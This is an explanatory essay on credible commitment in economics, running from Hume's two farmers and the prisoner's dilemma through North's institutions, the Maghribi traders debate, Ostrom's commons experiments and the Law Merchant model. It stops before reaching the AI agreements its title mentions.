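# Credible Commitment: How Institutions Make Promises Hold, from Douglass North to Agreements on AI Development

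## Why promises fail, and what North said institutions do about it

A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to expect the promisor to keep. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain why people, firms and governments often fail to make agreements that would benefit them all, because each can see that the other will later have reason to break its word. The American economic historian Douglass North, who shared the 1993 Nobel memorial prize in economics, made this problem central to his account of why some societies grew rich while most did not. He thought the difference lay largely in institutions, meaning the laws, customs and norms that allow someone to rely on a promise from a stranger or a king.

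### Two farmers

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, described the problem with two neighbouring grain farmers, here called Ann and Ben. Ann's corn is ripe today and Ben's will be ripe tomorrow, and each would bring in a better harvest with the other's help. Ben would have to help first and trust Ann to help him tomorrow. But they feel no kindness for each other, nothing obliges Ann to turn up, and by then she will already have what she wanted from him. Ben foresees this and doesn't help her, so she doesn't help him either, and in Hume's words "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security".

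Suppose help is worth 5 to the farmer who receives it and costs 2 in labour to the farmer who gives it. The possible results are then:

| | Ann helps tomorrow | Ann stays at home tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Ben helps today | Ben 3, Ann 3 | Ben −2, Ann 5 |
| Ben stays at home today | Ben 5, Ann −2 | Ben 0, Ann 0 |

Ann is 2 better off at home whatever Ben has done, and so is Ben if he takes Ann's choice as given. Yet both prefer 3 each to nothing each. Game theorists call any situation with this structure a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both confess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation are usually credited with discovering it. In early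 1950 they had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row, to see whether real players would end up at what is now called a Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can gain by changing only their own move. In the farmers' game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to stay at home.

Moving in turn does not solve the problem, even though Ann can see what Ben has done before she chooses. Ben works backward from tomorrow. If he helps, Ann's best reply is to stay at home, which leaves him with −2. He gets 0 if he does not help, so he does not. Ann cannot persuade him by announcing that she intends to help, because he has no reason to believe she will do so when she would gain by staying at home. Her freedom to choose leaves her worse off, since she would gain 3 if she could commit herself to helping before Ben decides.

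The same problem arises in many ordinary dealings. A buyer may have paid for a car while the seller still holds the title. An investor may give 10 to a partner, who grows it to 30 and can then return 20 or keep everything. An investor who expects the partner to keep everything won't hand over the 10.

### The weight of next year

Ann's calculation changes if she and Ben expect to meet at every harvest, and if Ben will never help her again after a single default. Staying at home still saves her 2 this year, but she loses 3 in every later year. How much that loss matters to her depends on her discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that she gives to a payoff one year later relative to the same payoff now. The lost years are worth 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ and so on, which adds up to 3δ/(1 − δ). She keeps her promise if this is at least 2, which requires δ to be at least 0.4. At δ = 0.8,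 the lost years are worth 12, six times what she saves by staying at home.

The same number can also stand for the chance that there will be another harvest together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the choice of reading makes little mathematical difference, and game theorists call both the "shadow of the future".

Patience doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. If both farmers know which harvest is their last, Ann will stay at home that year, so Ben will refuse to help her. In the year before, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so they won't help each other then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier harvest. Even with no known last harvest, "never help" is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, because Ann gains nothing by helping Ben if he is never going to help her. A well-known result called the folk theorem shows that if the farmers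 are patient enough, there are equilibria with any amount of cooperation, from none to all.

### When the best plan stops being best

Ann's best plan today is to get Ben's help and help him back, but once her corn is in the barn tomorrow, her best plan will be to stay at home. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan today stops being the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. The problem can arise without selfishness, because Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that it also affects a government that cares only about the public good.

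Their simplest case is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, so the government announces that it won't build dams or levees to protect any. People would stay away if they believed this, but they know that once the houses are standing, the government will find it better to protect them than to let them flood. So people build houses, and the army engineers then build the levees. Patents pose the problem in reverse. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it freely, but if people expected the government to do that, few would invest in inventions.

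Kydland and Prescott's model has two periods. The public makes a decision x₁ now and x₂ later, and the government chooses policies π₁ now and π₂ later so as to make social welfare S as large as possible. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how the public's decisions respond. Viewed from the start, the best later policy satisfies

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

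The last term is the effect of expected later policy on people's decisions in the first period, x₁, such as whether to build in the flood plain. By the second period the government can no longer change those decisions, so it ignores that term and picks a different policy. The two policies are the same only if expected policy does not affect people's early decisions, or if those decisions do not affect welfare.

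Kydland and Prescott's policymaker weighs every future consequence of each decision, but promises still fail because nothing makes a later policymaker care about expectations that people formed earlier. Another of their examples concerns inflation, and economists later used the same reasoning to argue for independent central banks.

### North's terms and his question

North (1991), in *Institutions*, defined institutions as the "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction". He divided them into formal rules, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, and informal constraints, such as customs, taboos and codes of conduct. Banks and parliaments are also called institutions in everyday English, but North called them organizations, meaning groups of people with a common purpose who act within the rules. A competition statute is an institution in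 his sense, and the agency that applies it is an organization. The distinction matters because organizations form to take up whatever opportunities the rules offer, so pirate organizations will form if the rules reward piracy, as North (1993) remarked in *Economic Performance through Time*.

North also used the term transaction costs, meaning the costs of measuring what the parties exchange and of enforcing the agreement. Ben has to find out whether Ann did a full day's work (measurement) and be able to do something about it if she did not (enforcement). These costs are large even in rich countries. North and the economist John Wallis estimated that the part that passes through markets, such as trade, finance and insurance, took up 25 percent of United States national product in 1870 and 45 percent in 1970. Where enforcement is doubtful, people add a premium for the risk that the other side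 will default. North (1990), in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance*, argued that for most of history this premium was high enough to prevent almost all complex exchange.

In his 1993 essay *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, North observed that game theorists already had an answer to the problem of binding people to agreements, which is that people will keep an agreement when they gain more by keeping it than by breaking it. He called that solution "more or less trivial". It specifies when people gain from cooperating but doesn't explain how they bring those conditions about, which was the question North posed. He cited the game theorist David Kreps, who had conceded that his field had not addressed where the rules come from.

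The complaint has force because the conditions that favour cooperation are hard to find. People cooperate easily when they are few, deal with each other repeatedly, and know each other's record. A village meets all of these conditions, but a modern economy, in which people pay strangers for goods of uncertain quality to arrive next month, usually meets none. North reasoned that to get cooperation there, institutions have to supply two things that village life already provides: information about who has cheated, and a reason for somebody to punish the cheat. People need a reason because punishment benefits everyone who might deal with the cheat later but burdens only the few who carry it out, so each would rather leave it to someone else.

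North was also criticizing the advice many economists gave the formerly communist countries in the early 1990s, which was to free their prices. These economists expected the rest to follow, but North saw little evidence that the necessary institutions would appear by themselves.

### A ruler who could take everything

North adopted the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's distinction between two senses in which a commitment can be credible. A commitment is credible in the "motivational" sense, or self-enforcing, if the promisor still wants to keep it when the time comes to act on it. It is credible in the "imperative" sense if the promisor cannot act otherwise, either because someone forces them to comply or because they have given up the power to choose. The stock example of an imperative commitment is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens.

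North illustrated the distinction with an absolute ruler who wants to be as rich as possible. The ruler can seize all his subjects' wealth, but then nobody will build up more for him to seize. He can force them to work and take everything above bare subsistence, but then he has to pay for the policing. North took this point from Yoram Barzel's study of slavery, in which owners granted enslaved people certain rights because close supervision cost more than it brought in. The ruler does better by promising to let his subjects keep part of whatever extra they produce.

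That promise is dangerous for both sides. Richer and freer subjects are better able to overthrow the ruler, and the ruler may wait until his subjects have accumulated wealth and then seize it. If they expect him to do this, they will not accumulate wealth, and he will be no richer than before.

A ruler can make his promise not to confiscate wealth credible in two ways. He may be able to ensure that he always gains more from continued taxation than from confiscation, which makes the promise self-enforcing. Or he can bind himself irreversibly by giving rights and coercive power to his subjects or their representatives. North judged that rulers' self-restraint had seldom lasted long, and that a capital market needed the second, stronger kind of commitment, as in the English settlement of 1688.

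A ruler's self-restraint fails when the future taxes he would lose by confiscating are worth less to him than the extra he could take now. Imagine a kingdom with wealth of 100 that the ruler could seize, and that yields 10 a year in tax. Confiscation brings him 90 more this year than taxation would, but ends the tax for good. With a discount factor of 0.95, all taxes from next year on are worth 10 × 0.95/0.05 = 190 to him now, so he keeps his word. Suppose a war then gives him a one-in-five chance each year of losing his throne. His effective discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, the future taxes are worth about 32, and he confiscates, though he is no greedier than before. A fiscal crisis has the same effect by making cash this year worth far more than cash later, and so does old age, unless the ruler cares about what his heir will inherit. Subjects can make the same calculation, so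 if they think a war is likely, they will hold back from investing while the country is still at peace.

North did not think the ruler's calculation alone explained European history. It fits England, which fought no foreign wars on its own soil after the Norman conquest, but not the Netherlands, which pioneered efficient markets during its long struggle for independence from Spain. Part of his answer was that war also pushed rulers the other way, because in a continent of small competing states, those desperate for revenue could get it by striking bargains over property rights with the people who had money. If that is right, a threatened ruler may be both the most tempted to break a promise and the most in need of making it believable, and which pressure prevails depends on whether anyone is strong enough to bargain with him.

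### A working inequality

Both the farmers and the ruler fit a single inequality. It is a simplification, but one that will serve for cases as different as a merchant's contract and an arms treaty. A promise holds when

G ≤ p × (L + F).

Here G is what the promisor gains by breaking the promise, and p is the probability that others detect the breach. L is the discounted value to the promisor of the future cooperation it would lose, and F is any penalty it would pay or bond it would forfeit.

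In Ann's case, δ = 0.8, so L is 12. Suppose she turns up in Ben's field but can idle behind a hedge, saving the same 2 in labour, and Ben will notice only one time in ten. With no penalty, the right-hand side is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2, which is less than 2, so she idles. If Ben checks often enough to catch her one time in five, it rises to 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 and she works. Alternatively, Ann can leave grain worth 10 with the miller, who will give it to Ben if he catches her. The right-hand side is then 0.1 × (12 + 10) = 2.2, and again she works. Ben's time and the miller's fee are transaction costs, and if they come to more than the farmers gain from helping each other, the promise is not worth securing.

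The inequality assumes that detection leads to punishment, but the people who ought to punish may prefer not to. It also leaves out false accusations, which destroy cooperation between parties who have both behaved well. Norms enter partly through G, because an honest person who would be ashamed to idle gains less from idling than the labour saved suggests. Coercion by a court or an army belongs in F. The inequality does not apply to a promisor who, like Ulysses, has truly given up the power to choose.

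### Why written rules were not enough for North

North built on the work of the economist Ronald Coase, who had shown that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach the arrangement that maximizes total income, whatever their institutions. Since bargaining is costly, institutions matter. North objected that neither Coase nor most of his followers had asked where property rights come from. Oliver Williamson explained why firms choose one contract or form of organization over another, and treated these choices as efficient responses to competition. North admired that work but thought it assumed away his problem, since most economies in history never acquired the rules under which competition leads to efficient choices. He saw no general tendency for good institutions to drive out bad ones, because those with the bargaining power to write the formal rules usually write them to suit themselves.

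North was also wary of well-meant rules. Parliament's victory over the English crown is the favourite example of a constitution that made a government's promises believable, but North doubted that such a framework is sufficient. Legislators can change the law overnight, while the norms that lead people to obey it change slowly, and a country that copies another's laws will get different results. His evidence was mostly that the same constitution had worked differently when imposed on different societies. This shows that something besides the text matters, but not that norms are the cause, and North admitted that it is extremely hard to devise clear tests of their importance. He also quoted at length the political scientist William Riker, who suspected that free peoples have free constitutions because they were already free.

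The hardest problem is restraining the enforcer. North thought that trade among strangers on a modern scale needs a third party with the power to coerce, and that the state can fill this role most efficiently. But the people who run a state have their own interests and can use the same power to break contracts. "If we cannot do without the state, we cannot do with it either," he wrote. He added that nobody yet knew how to create a state that would enforce contracts without taking the parties' wealth.

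## Reputation, norms and group punishment

Ann helps Ben because she will want his help again next year. A merchant who trades over long distances often has no such reason to be honest, since he may deal with the same partner only once in several years and loses little if that partner never trusts him again. He loses far more if people he never cheated also stop trusting him. A community can therefore give its members a reason to be honest even when they rarely meet twice, but only if bystanders hear about cheating and have a reason to punish it.

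### One grudge or fifty

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, worked out the conditions in a model. In each trade, both parties choose to be honest or to cheat. If both are honest, each earns 1, and if both cheat, neither earns anything. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. In the model, α − β is less than 2, so the pair earns less in total when one cheats than when both are honest.

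Suppose α = 2.5 and β = 2, and a merchant makes one trade a month, with fifty partners in turn. A payoff next month is worth 0.98 of the same payoff now. The merchant gains 1.5 by cheating a partner. If only that partner refuses all later trade with him, he loses 1 every fifty months. Since 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.36, those losses are worth only 0.57 today, so he cheats. If he traded with the same partner every month, the lost trades would be worth 49.

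Suppose all the merchants follow a rule that Milgrom and colleagues call Adjusted Tit-for-Tat. Everyone starts in good standing and trades honestly. A merchant who breaks the rule loses his good standing, and his next partner, if in good standing, cheats him. The offender regains his good standing by dealing honestly with that partner anyway and bearing the loss. The partner who punishes him need not be the one he cheated.

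Theorem 1 of the paper gives the condition under which this rule is an equilibrium, whatever the order in which the traders meet:

δ ≥ max[β/(1 + β), (α − 1)/(1 + β)].

Equilibrium here is stricter than Nash equilibrium because following the rule must be in a trader's interest at every point, even after someone has cheated. The term (α − 1)/(1 + β) comes from the temptation to cheat in the first place. A trader who cheats gains α − 1 now but gets −β instead of 1 in his next trade, so he does at least as well by being honest if δ(1 + β) is at least α − 1.

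The term β/(1 + β) comes from the temptation to resist punishment. An offender who submits gets −β now and 1 next time. If he cheats his punisher instead, he gets 0 now but −β next time. He submits if −β + δ is at least −δβ, which means δ must be at least β/(1 + β).

With the numbers above, the two terms are 0.67 and 0.5, and the merchant's discount factor of 0.98 is well above both. Cheating would bring him 1.5 this month and cost him 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 next month. If his discount factor were 0.6, he would rather cheat his punisher than submit, so the threat of punishment would not keep him honest.

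Punishment is easier in the model than it usually is, because the punisher profits by cheating the offender. In a boycott, the punisher gives up a trade that might have been good. Milgrom and colleagues answer that a merchant who fails to punish when he should is himself liable to punishment. That works in principle, but it requires other merchants to notice that he traded with someone he should have refused.

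So the members must know a good deal about each other. To follow the rule, a merchant needs to know his own record and whether his partner broke the rule in the partner's last trade. A partner who cheated somebody may have been punishing an offender, so the merchant also has to know something about the past of the person who was cheated. Milgrom and colleagues cite a result by the economist Michihiro Kandori that players need at least two periods of each partner's history to sustain honesty. They also show that if no two traders ever meet twice and nobody knows anything about a new partner's past, the only equilibrium is for everyone to cheat every time.

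Most real communities lie in between. Suppose that news of an offence sometimes fails to reach the offender's next partner, and that everyone then forgets the offence. In the inequality G ≤ p × (L + F), G is 1.5, L is 2.94, F is zero, and p is the chance that the news arrives. The merchant stays honest if p is at least 0.51. An offender facing punishment saves 2 by resisting, so he submits only if p is at least 0.68. The merchants can therefore miss nearly a third of all offences, but not half of them. News may not travel that reliably in a large community with slow post, which is why Milgrom and colleagues thought medieval fairs needed private judges.

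### The Maghribi traders

The most famous historical case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the Muslim lands west of Egypt who did business across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Their letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat, or Old Cairo, kept discarded writings that might contain the name of God in a storeroom called a geniza. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents by or about the traders, mostly letters between merchants and their agents.

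A merchant in Fustat who shipped pepper to Palermo relied on an agent there to sell it. The agent could report a lower price than he received and pocket the difference, and the merchant would find this hard to prove. The economic historian Avner Greif argued from 1989 onwards that the traders solved this problem through what he called a coalition. Members hired only other members as agents, and never hired anyone who had cheated another member. If a known cheat shipped goods of his own, members did not regard an agent who robbed him as a cheat.

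Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, used a model to explain how such an arrangement could last. The model is most useful for explaining why merchants who were not cheated would also avoid the cheat. An agent whom nobody else will hire has less to lose by cheating again, so an employer would have to pay him more to keep him honest than he would pay an agent with a clean record. Each merchant therefore prefers the clean agent out of self-interest, even if he thinks the cheat is no more dishonest by nature than anyone else. No one has to punish merchants who break the boycott, unlike in the one that Milgrom and colleagues describe. But this works only if merchants expect one another to avoid the cheat. If they thought that only the victim would respond, the cheat would have as much to lose as any other agent, and they would have no reason to avoid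 him.

Greif's direct evidence consists of a few disputes in the letters. Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, complained that a correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters after rumours spread that Abūn had embezzled a Maghribi elder's money. In another letter he wrote that nobody "in these lands" would go into partnership with him. A merchant in Fustat accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, an agent in Tunisia, of keeping the proceeds of a sale, and Yaḥyā reported that people who owed him money were now conspiring to withhold it.

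Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, two economic historians at Cambridge, read the same letters very differently in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008). They argued that the traders routinely drew up partnership deeds in court, certified their accounts there and sued one another, before Muslim judges as well as Jewish ones. They found partnerships with Muslims that a closed coalition should have ruled out. They also doubted that news travelled well enough to support a boycott. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died, and many letters angrily deny what the writer's rivals had been saying. If a cheat could end a boycott by compensating his victim, as Greif supposed, merchants had a motive to make false accusations.

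Their 2012 article, also called *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, repeated that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition had existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents. But it accepted that some traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped with informal enforcement. This concession is much closer to Greif's position than the article's tone suggests.

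Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, answered Edwards and Ogilvie case by case. The "court" in which people had spoken against Abūn, he argued, was a *majlis*, which could be any gathering place, such as a hall or courtyard. The merchant who accused Yaḥyā had already appealed to a court "various times" without result, and was now threatening to tell Jewish communities everywhere what Yaḥyā had done. By Greif's count, the works that Edwards and Ogilvie cited contained only four disputes between merchants and agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts, and their footnotes cited one case thirteen times. His earlier rebuttal, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), had objected that most of their court examples came from settling the estates of dead traders, where legal procedure was compulsory. Greif had never denied that the traders used courts,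 but he claimed that courts did little to stop an agent overseas from cheating.

He answered the objection about slow communication by arguing that merchants only had to be able to find out about an agent before hiring him, which is much less demanding than all of them hearing about every offence.

The dealings between Khallūf ben Mūsā in Palermo and Yeshū‘ā ben Isma‘īl in Alexandria show why the letters have not settled the matter. Their relationship involved concern for reputation, disregard for it and recourse to law. Khallūf sold Yeshū‘ā's pepper at a low price because he feared suspicion if he waited. He later sold his own pepper for more and shared the gain, although the law did not oblige him to and he was planning to do less business with Yeshū‘ā. Greif interprets this as Khallūf protecting his reputation with everyone else. Yet Khallūf also told Yeshū‘ā that he would never have become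 his partner "had I listened to what people say", so he had heard the gossip and ignored it. According to Gil's dating, the two had a legal dispute over their accounts twelve years later, and a group of elders proposed the settlement.

Greif's counts give his model some support, but less than he claims. Among at least 550 Maghribi agents and partners, he found evidence of only six to ten Muslims. His model predicts that merchants will seldom hire outsiders, who have less to gain from a good name within the group, so a few Muslim partners do not refute it. But the records come from a synagogue's storeroom and may underrepresent dealings with Muslims, and a shared language and religion would also have led traders to prefer their own people. Greif also found that 71 percent of the Maghribi traders who appear repeatedly acted as both merchants and agents, compared with 21 percent in twelfth-century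 Genoa. He explains this by saying that an agent with his own goods abroad has more to lose, because others can seize or withhold them. A simpler explanation is that the traders usually worked through the *suhba*, an exchange of services of equal value without wages, so they would naturally appear in both roles.

Specialists who were not part of the original dispute have taken positions between the two sides. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, accepted much of the criticism of Greif but found that the business community, acting as a group, did help to enforce agreements. She later became more skeptical. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein quotes her as finding no evidence that the merchants ever excluded a full member or had the power to do so, and as calling reputation a "very minor plank" on top of markets and law.

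Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, examined about 200 of the letters and concluded that reputation could have supported the trade without a closed coalition. Traders in each port knew one another well, and a smaller number of ties linked the ports, so news could reach most people in a few steps. Her argument fits Theorem 1, which requires news to reach the next partner but doesn't require a membership list. She claims only that reputation could have supported the trade this way, not that it did.

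The evidence supports a modest claim that an accusation could damage a trader's dealings with people he had not wronged, and that traders feared this enough to change how they behaved. Nobody has shown that a closed group expelled its cheats, or that reputation alone sustained the trade. Better letters might not settle these questions, since an effective deterrent leaves few traces. If traders rarely sued their agents, that could be because courts were useless or because the prospect of a lawsuit kept agents honest. Boycotts could be scarce for the same two reasons. Goldberg also found that Abūn had little success in finding new associates even after he cleared his name of embezzlement.

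### Words, fines and both

Unlike a historian, an experimenter can give some groups the power to punish and withhold it from others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner did this in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1991). The title is a reply to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. The researchers pointed out that fishers, irrigators and herders had often made commitments to one another, watched each other and punished violators without any outside authority. They wanted to know how much talking and punishing each contributed to keeping such commitments.

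Eight players shared a resource that worked somewhat like a fishing ground. In the main version, each player had 25 tokens a round to divide between a safe investment, which paid 5 per token, and the shared resource. If the group put X tokens into the resource, it yielded 23X − 0.25X² in total, and each player received a share in proportion to the tokens they put in. The group's gain over the safe investment was therefore 18X − 0.25X², which peaks at 324 when the group invests 36 tokens. But each token a player adds reduces the other players' returns. If all eight consider only their own payoffs, each invests 8 tokens, or 64 in all, and the gain falls to 128, about 39 percent of the maximum.

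Some groups could talk, once or repeatedly, though nothing bound them to keep what they promised. Others could pay a fee to fine another player several times that amount. Others could do both, and a few groups decided for themselves, after one discussion, whether to have fines at all. The average results were:

| What the players could do | Share of possible gain | After deducting fees and fines |
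|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, then choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |
| Talk once, then choose to have no fines | 56% | 56% |

Players who could not talk to each other did even worse than the 39 percent predicted for selfish players. Talking helped a great deal, even though the game had a known end, which in theory should have made cooperation unravel as it does between Ann and Ben.

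Players who could fine each other but not talk spent so much on punishment that they finished worse off than groups without fines. They had never agreed what counted as overuse. Most fines fell on heavy investors, but some looked like revenge by players who had themselves been fined. Groups that could fine and had held one discussion beforehand ended up with two-thirds of the possible gain.

Groups that chose fines for themselves kept nine-tenths of it, but there were only a handful of them, and groups willing to accept fines may have been readier to cooperate anyway. The rise from 9 to 67 percent is better evidence because the experimenters decided who could talk.

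Later work supports the main pattern. In 2010 Marco Janssen, working with Ostrom and others, had players harvest tokens from a shared field on a computer screen in real time. Harvests rose when players could talk to each other, but not when they could only pay to fine each other.

### When people punish the cooperators

Fines do nothing for cooperation if they fall on the wrong people. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found in 2008 that this often happens in some places. They ran the same experiment with students in sixteen cities, from Boston to Muscat. Players in groups of four each received 20 tokens a round and could put any number into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every player in the group, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor got back only 0.4. After each round, players could spend a token to take three from someone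 else.

When players could fine each other, students in Boston contributed an average of 18 of their 20 tokens, while students in Athens contributed fewer than 6. Players nearly everywhere fined those who contributed less than they did, but players in Athens, Muscat and several other cities also often fined people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues called this antisocial punishment. Some of it was probably retaliation by free riders who guessed that the generous players had fined them earlier. Antisocial punishment was more common where surveys found people more willing to excuse tax evasion or fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weak.

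A 2013 meta-analysis of 83 studies in 18 societies, by Daniel Balliet and Paul Van Lange, found that punishment raised cooperation more in societies with higher trust. This weakens the case for using fines as a substitute for trust, since they work best where people already trust each other.

These experiments are a better test of North's claim that formal rules work badly when they clash with norms. He relied on countries with copied constitutions, but those countries also differed in wealth, neighbours and much else. In all sixteen cities, the game had the same written rules and stakes, yet cooperation ranged from nearly complete to very low. Something the players brought with them evidently determined how the rules worked.

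This does not show that norms were the original cause. The experimenters could not assign norms to cities, and years of living under bad courts may have taught people to resent those who enforce rules. The experiment by Ostrom and colleagues fills part of this gap. Its players created a small norm by agreeing how much each should take, and the same kind of fine that had been ruinous without an agreement became useful.

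North's claim may be too narrow, because a formal rule can weaken a norm that it agrees with. Masten and Prüfer (2013), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, modelled traders who can rely on a community's boycott, on a court, or on both. The boycott helps the court by deterring cheating in some trades where the court's penalty alone would be too small. But the court weakens the boycott, because traders who would once have refused to deal with a known cheat can now trade with one under the court's protection. The cheat therefore loses less from a bad reputation, even though the court and the community condemn the same conduct. No one has measured the size of this effect in an actual market, and the model cannot supply that figure.

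### Small fines and nearby guards

Ostrom had begun in the field. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed, in some cases for centuries, with others where cooperation had failed. She found eight features that the lasting ones tended to share, and called them design principles:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
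2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
6. Users have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
7. The government leaves users free to organize themselves.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones nested inside them.

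Monitoring by users bears on North's question of why anyone would bother to punish a cheat. Some communities rewarded people for enforcing the rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who caught people putting too many cows on the common pasture could keep half of the fine. Other communities arranged the work so that watching took almost no effort. Where Spanish farmers took turns drawing water from a canal, the next farmer was usually there waiting and would see at once if the one before him ran over his time.

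The small first penalties are harder to explain with the inequality. If F is tiny, the right-hand side barely changes, and a rational farmer short of water should steal it and pay the fine. Ostrom's explanation was that many people willingly follow a rule as long as they believe others do. A small fine shows the offender that somebody is watching and assures everybody else that they are not the only ones obeying. It also does less harm if the monitor has made a mistake or a farmer has broken the rule once in a desperate season. Similarly, in the theorem of Milgrom and colleagues, a trader who defaults once loses his next trade but then returns to good standing. A community that expelled people at the first offence would lose useful members and give the rest a reason to hide what they knew.

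Ostrom drew her principles from the cases they explain, so they had to be tested on others. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found the principles well supported. The studies mostly describe users who lived near each other and depended on the same water or land, which probably made it easiest for them to watch one another.

Irrigation in Nepal is the closest thing to a field test of North's ideas. Ostrom and her colleagues compared systems run by farmers with systems run by government agencies. The farmers' systems generally grew more rice, shared water more fairly between the head and the tail of the canal, and stayed in better repair, even though the agencies' systems often had better-built dams and canals. Farmers were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of system, but the differences held when the researchers allowed for terrain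 and size.

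## Judges without police: the Law Merchant model

If merchants punish cheats by refusing to deal with them, it is not obvious why they also need courts. Suppose Jan, a Flemish cloth seller, shows a fine sample to Pietro of Genoa at a fair, takes his money, and later delivers poor cloth. Pietro can win a judgment against Jan, but the judge has no bailiffs in Flanders to enforce it. Jan therefore has no reason to pay unless other merchants would shun him for refusing, and if they would, the judge looks unnecessary.

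In their 1990 article on this puzzle, Milgrom and colleagues argued that merchants can shun a cheat only if they know who he is, and that a court can identify him even if it has no power to seize anything. They called the judge in their model the Law Merchant, which is also the usual name for the commercial law that medieval traders supposedly shared.

### What strangers do

Theorem 2 of the article describes trade without such a judge. It uses an arrangement from the economist Robert Townsend, in which two endless lines of traders walk past each other in opposite directions. At each step Jan trades with whoever is opposite him. He never meets that person again, and nothing he does can affect anyone he meets later, even indirectly. Cheating earns him more whether or not his partner is honest, so he cheats every time, and so does everyone else. Patience makes no difference, because Jan's future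 is the same whatever he does today.

The result depends on this extreme way of matching traders. Kandori found that under some other ways of matching, traders who know nothing about each other's past can still sustain honest trade. But he called such arrangements brittle, because even a minor disturbance can make honest trade break down.

Keeping every trader fully informed about every other would restore the incentive to be honest, but it would be very expensive. It would also require merchants to do things that mostly benefit other people. Pietro has already lost his money, so if he spends more to document the fraud, he mainly helps Jan's future partners. A merchant who looks into a partner's past helps deter cheating throughout the community, but he bears the cost alone, and nobody will know if he skips the inquiry.

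### Six steps

The judge in the model keeps records and settles disputes. Each trade now has six steps:

1. Before trading, Jan and Pietro may each pay Q to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments. Each learns whether the other has asked.
2. They trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. Either may appeal to the judge at a cost of C, but only if he paid for the query in step 1.
4. The judge finds out what happened, without error. If the person who appealed was honest and the other cheated, the judge awards him J.
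5. The cheat pays the judgment or refuses. Paying costs him f(J), which is at least J and may be more, because he may lose something by selling assets or sending money a long way.
6. The judge records any unpaid judgment permanently.

Nobody can force a cheat to pay in step 5. Milgrom and colleagues asked when merchants would nevertheless follow a simple code. Under this code, a merchant with a clean record always makes the query, and he trades honestly if his partner has also made the query and has a clean record. If his partner cheats him, he appeals. If he cheats and loses the case, he pays the judgment. Nobody trades honestly with a merchant who has an unpaid judgment, so in effect they refuse to trade with him.

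The first step gives merchants a reason to check their partners' records. A merchant who does not pay for the query can't sue, so his partner can safely cheat him. He therefore pays to protect himself, and his check also benefits everyone else. Merchants boycott out of self-interest too. A merchant with an unpaid judgment has no good name left to lose, so his partners expect him to cheat and protect themselves.

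Theorem 3 gives the condition under which the code is an equilibrium:

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The left-hand side is what Jan's future trade is worth to him today. He earns 1 from each honest trade and pays Q for the query, and δ is his discount factor from one trade to the next. He would lose all his future trade if he left a judgment unpaid, so he pays as long as paying costs him no more than that trade is worth. Otherwise, he refuses and leaves for good.

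The judgment must also cost Jan at least α − 1, the extra profit he made by cheating. Otherwise he could cheat, pay the judgment and still gain. Finally, f(J) must be at least f(C), or equivalently, J must be at least C. If the award doesn't cover the cost of an appeal, Pietro won't make one, and the judge will never learn what Jan did.

A court with bailiffs can usually deter more cheating by imposing larger fines, as long as the offender has property to seize. The court in the model has no bailiffs, so a fine above the upper limit deters nothing, because the cheat will refuse to pay it.

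### A system with almost no slack

Milgrom and colleagues illustrated the condition with deliberately harsh numbers. The query costs a third of the profit from an honest trade (Q = 0.33), and an appeal costs three times that profit (C = 3). Half of any wealth transferred is lost. Cheating pays seven times as much as honesty (α = 7), and δ is 0.9.

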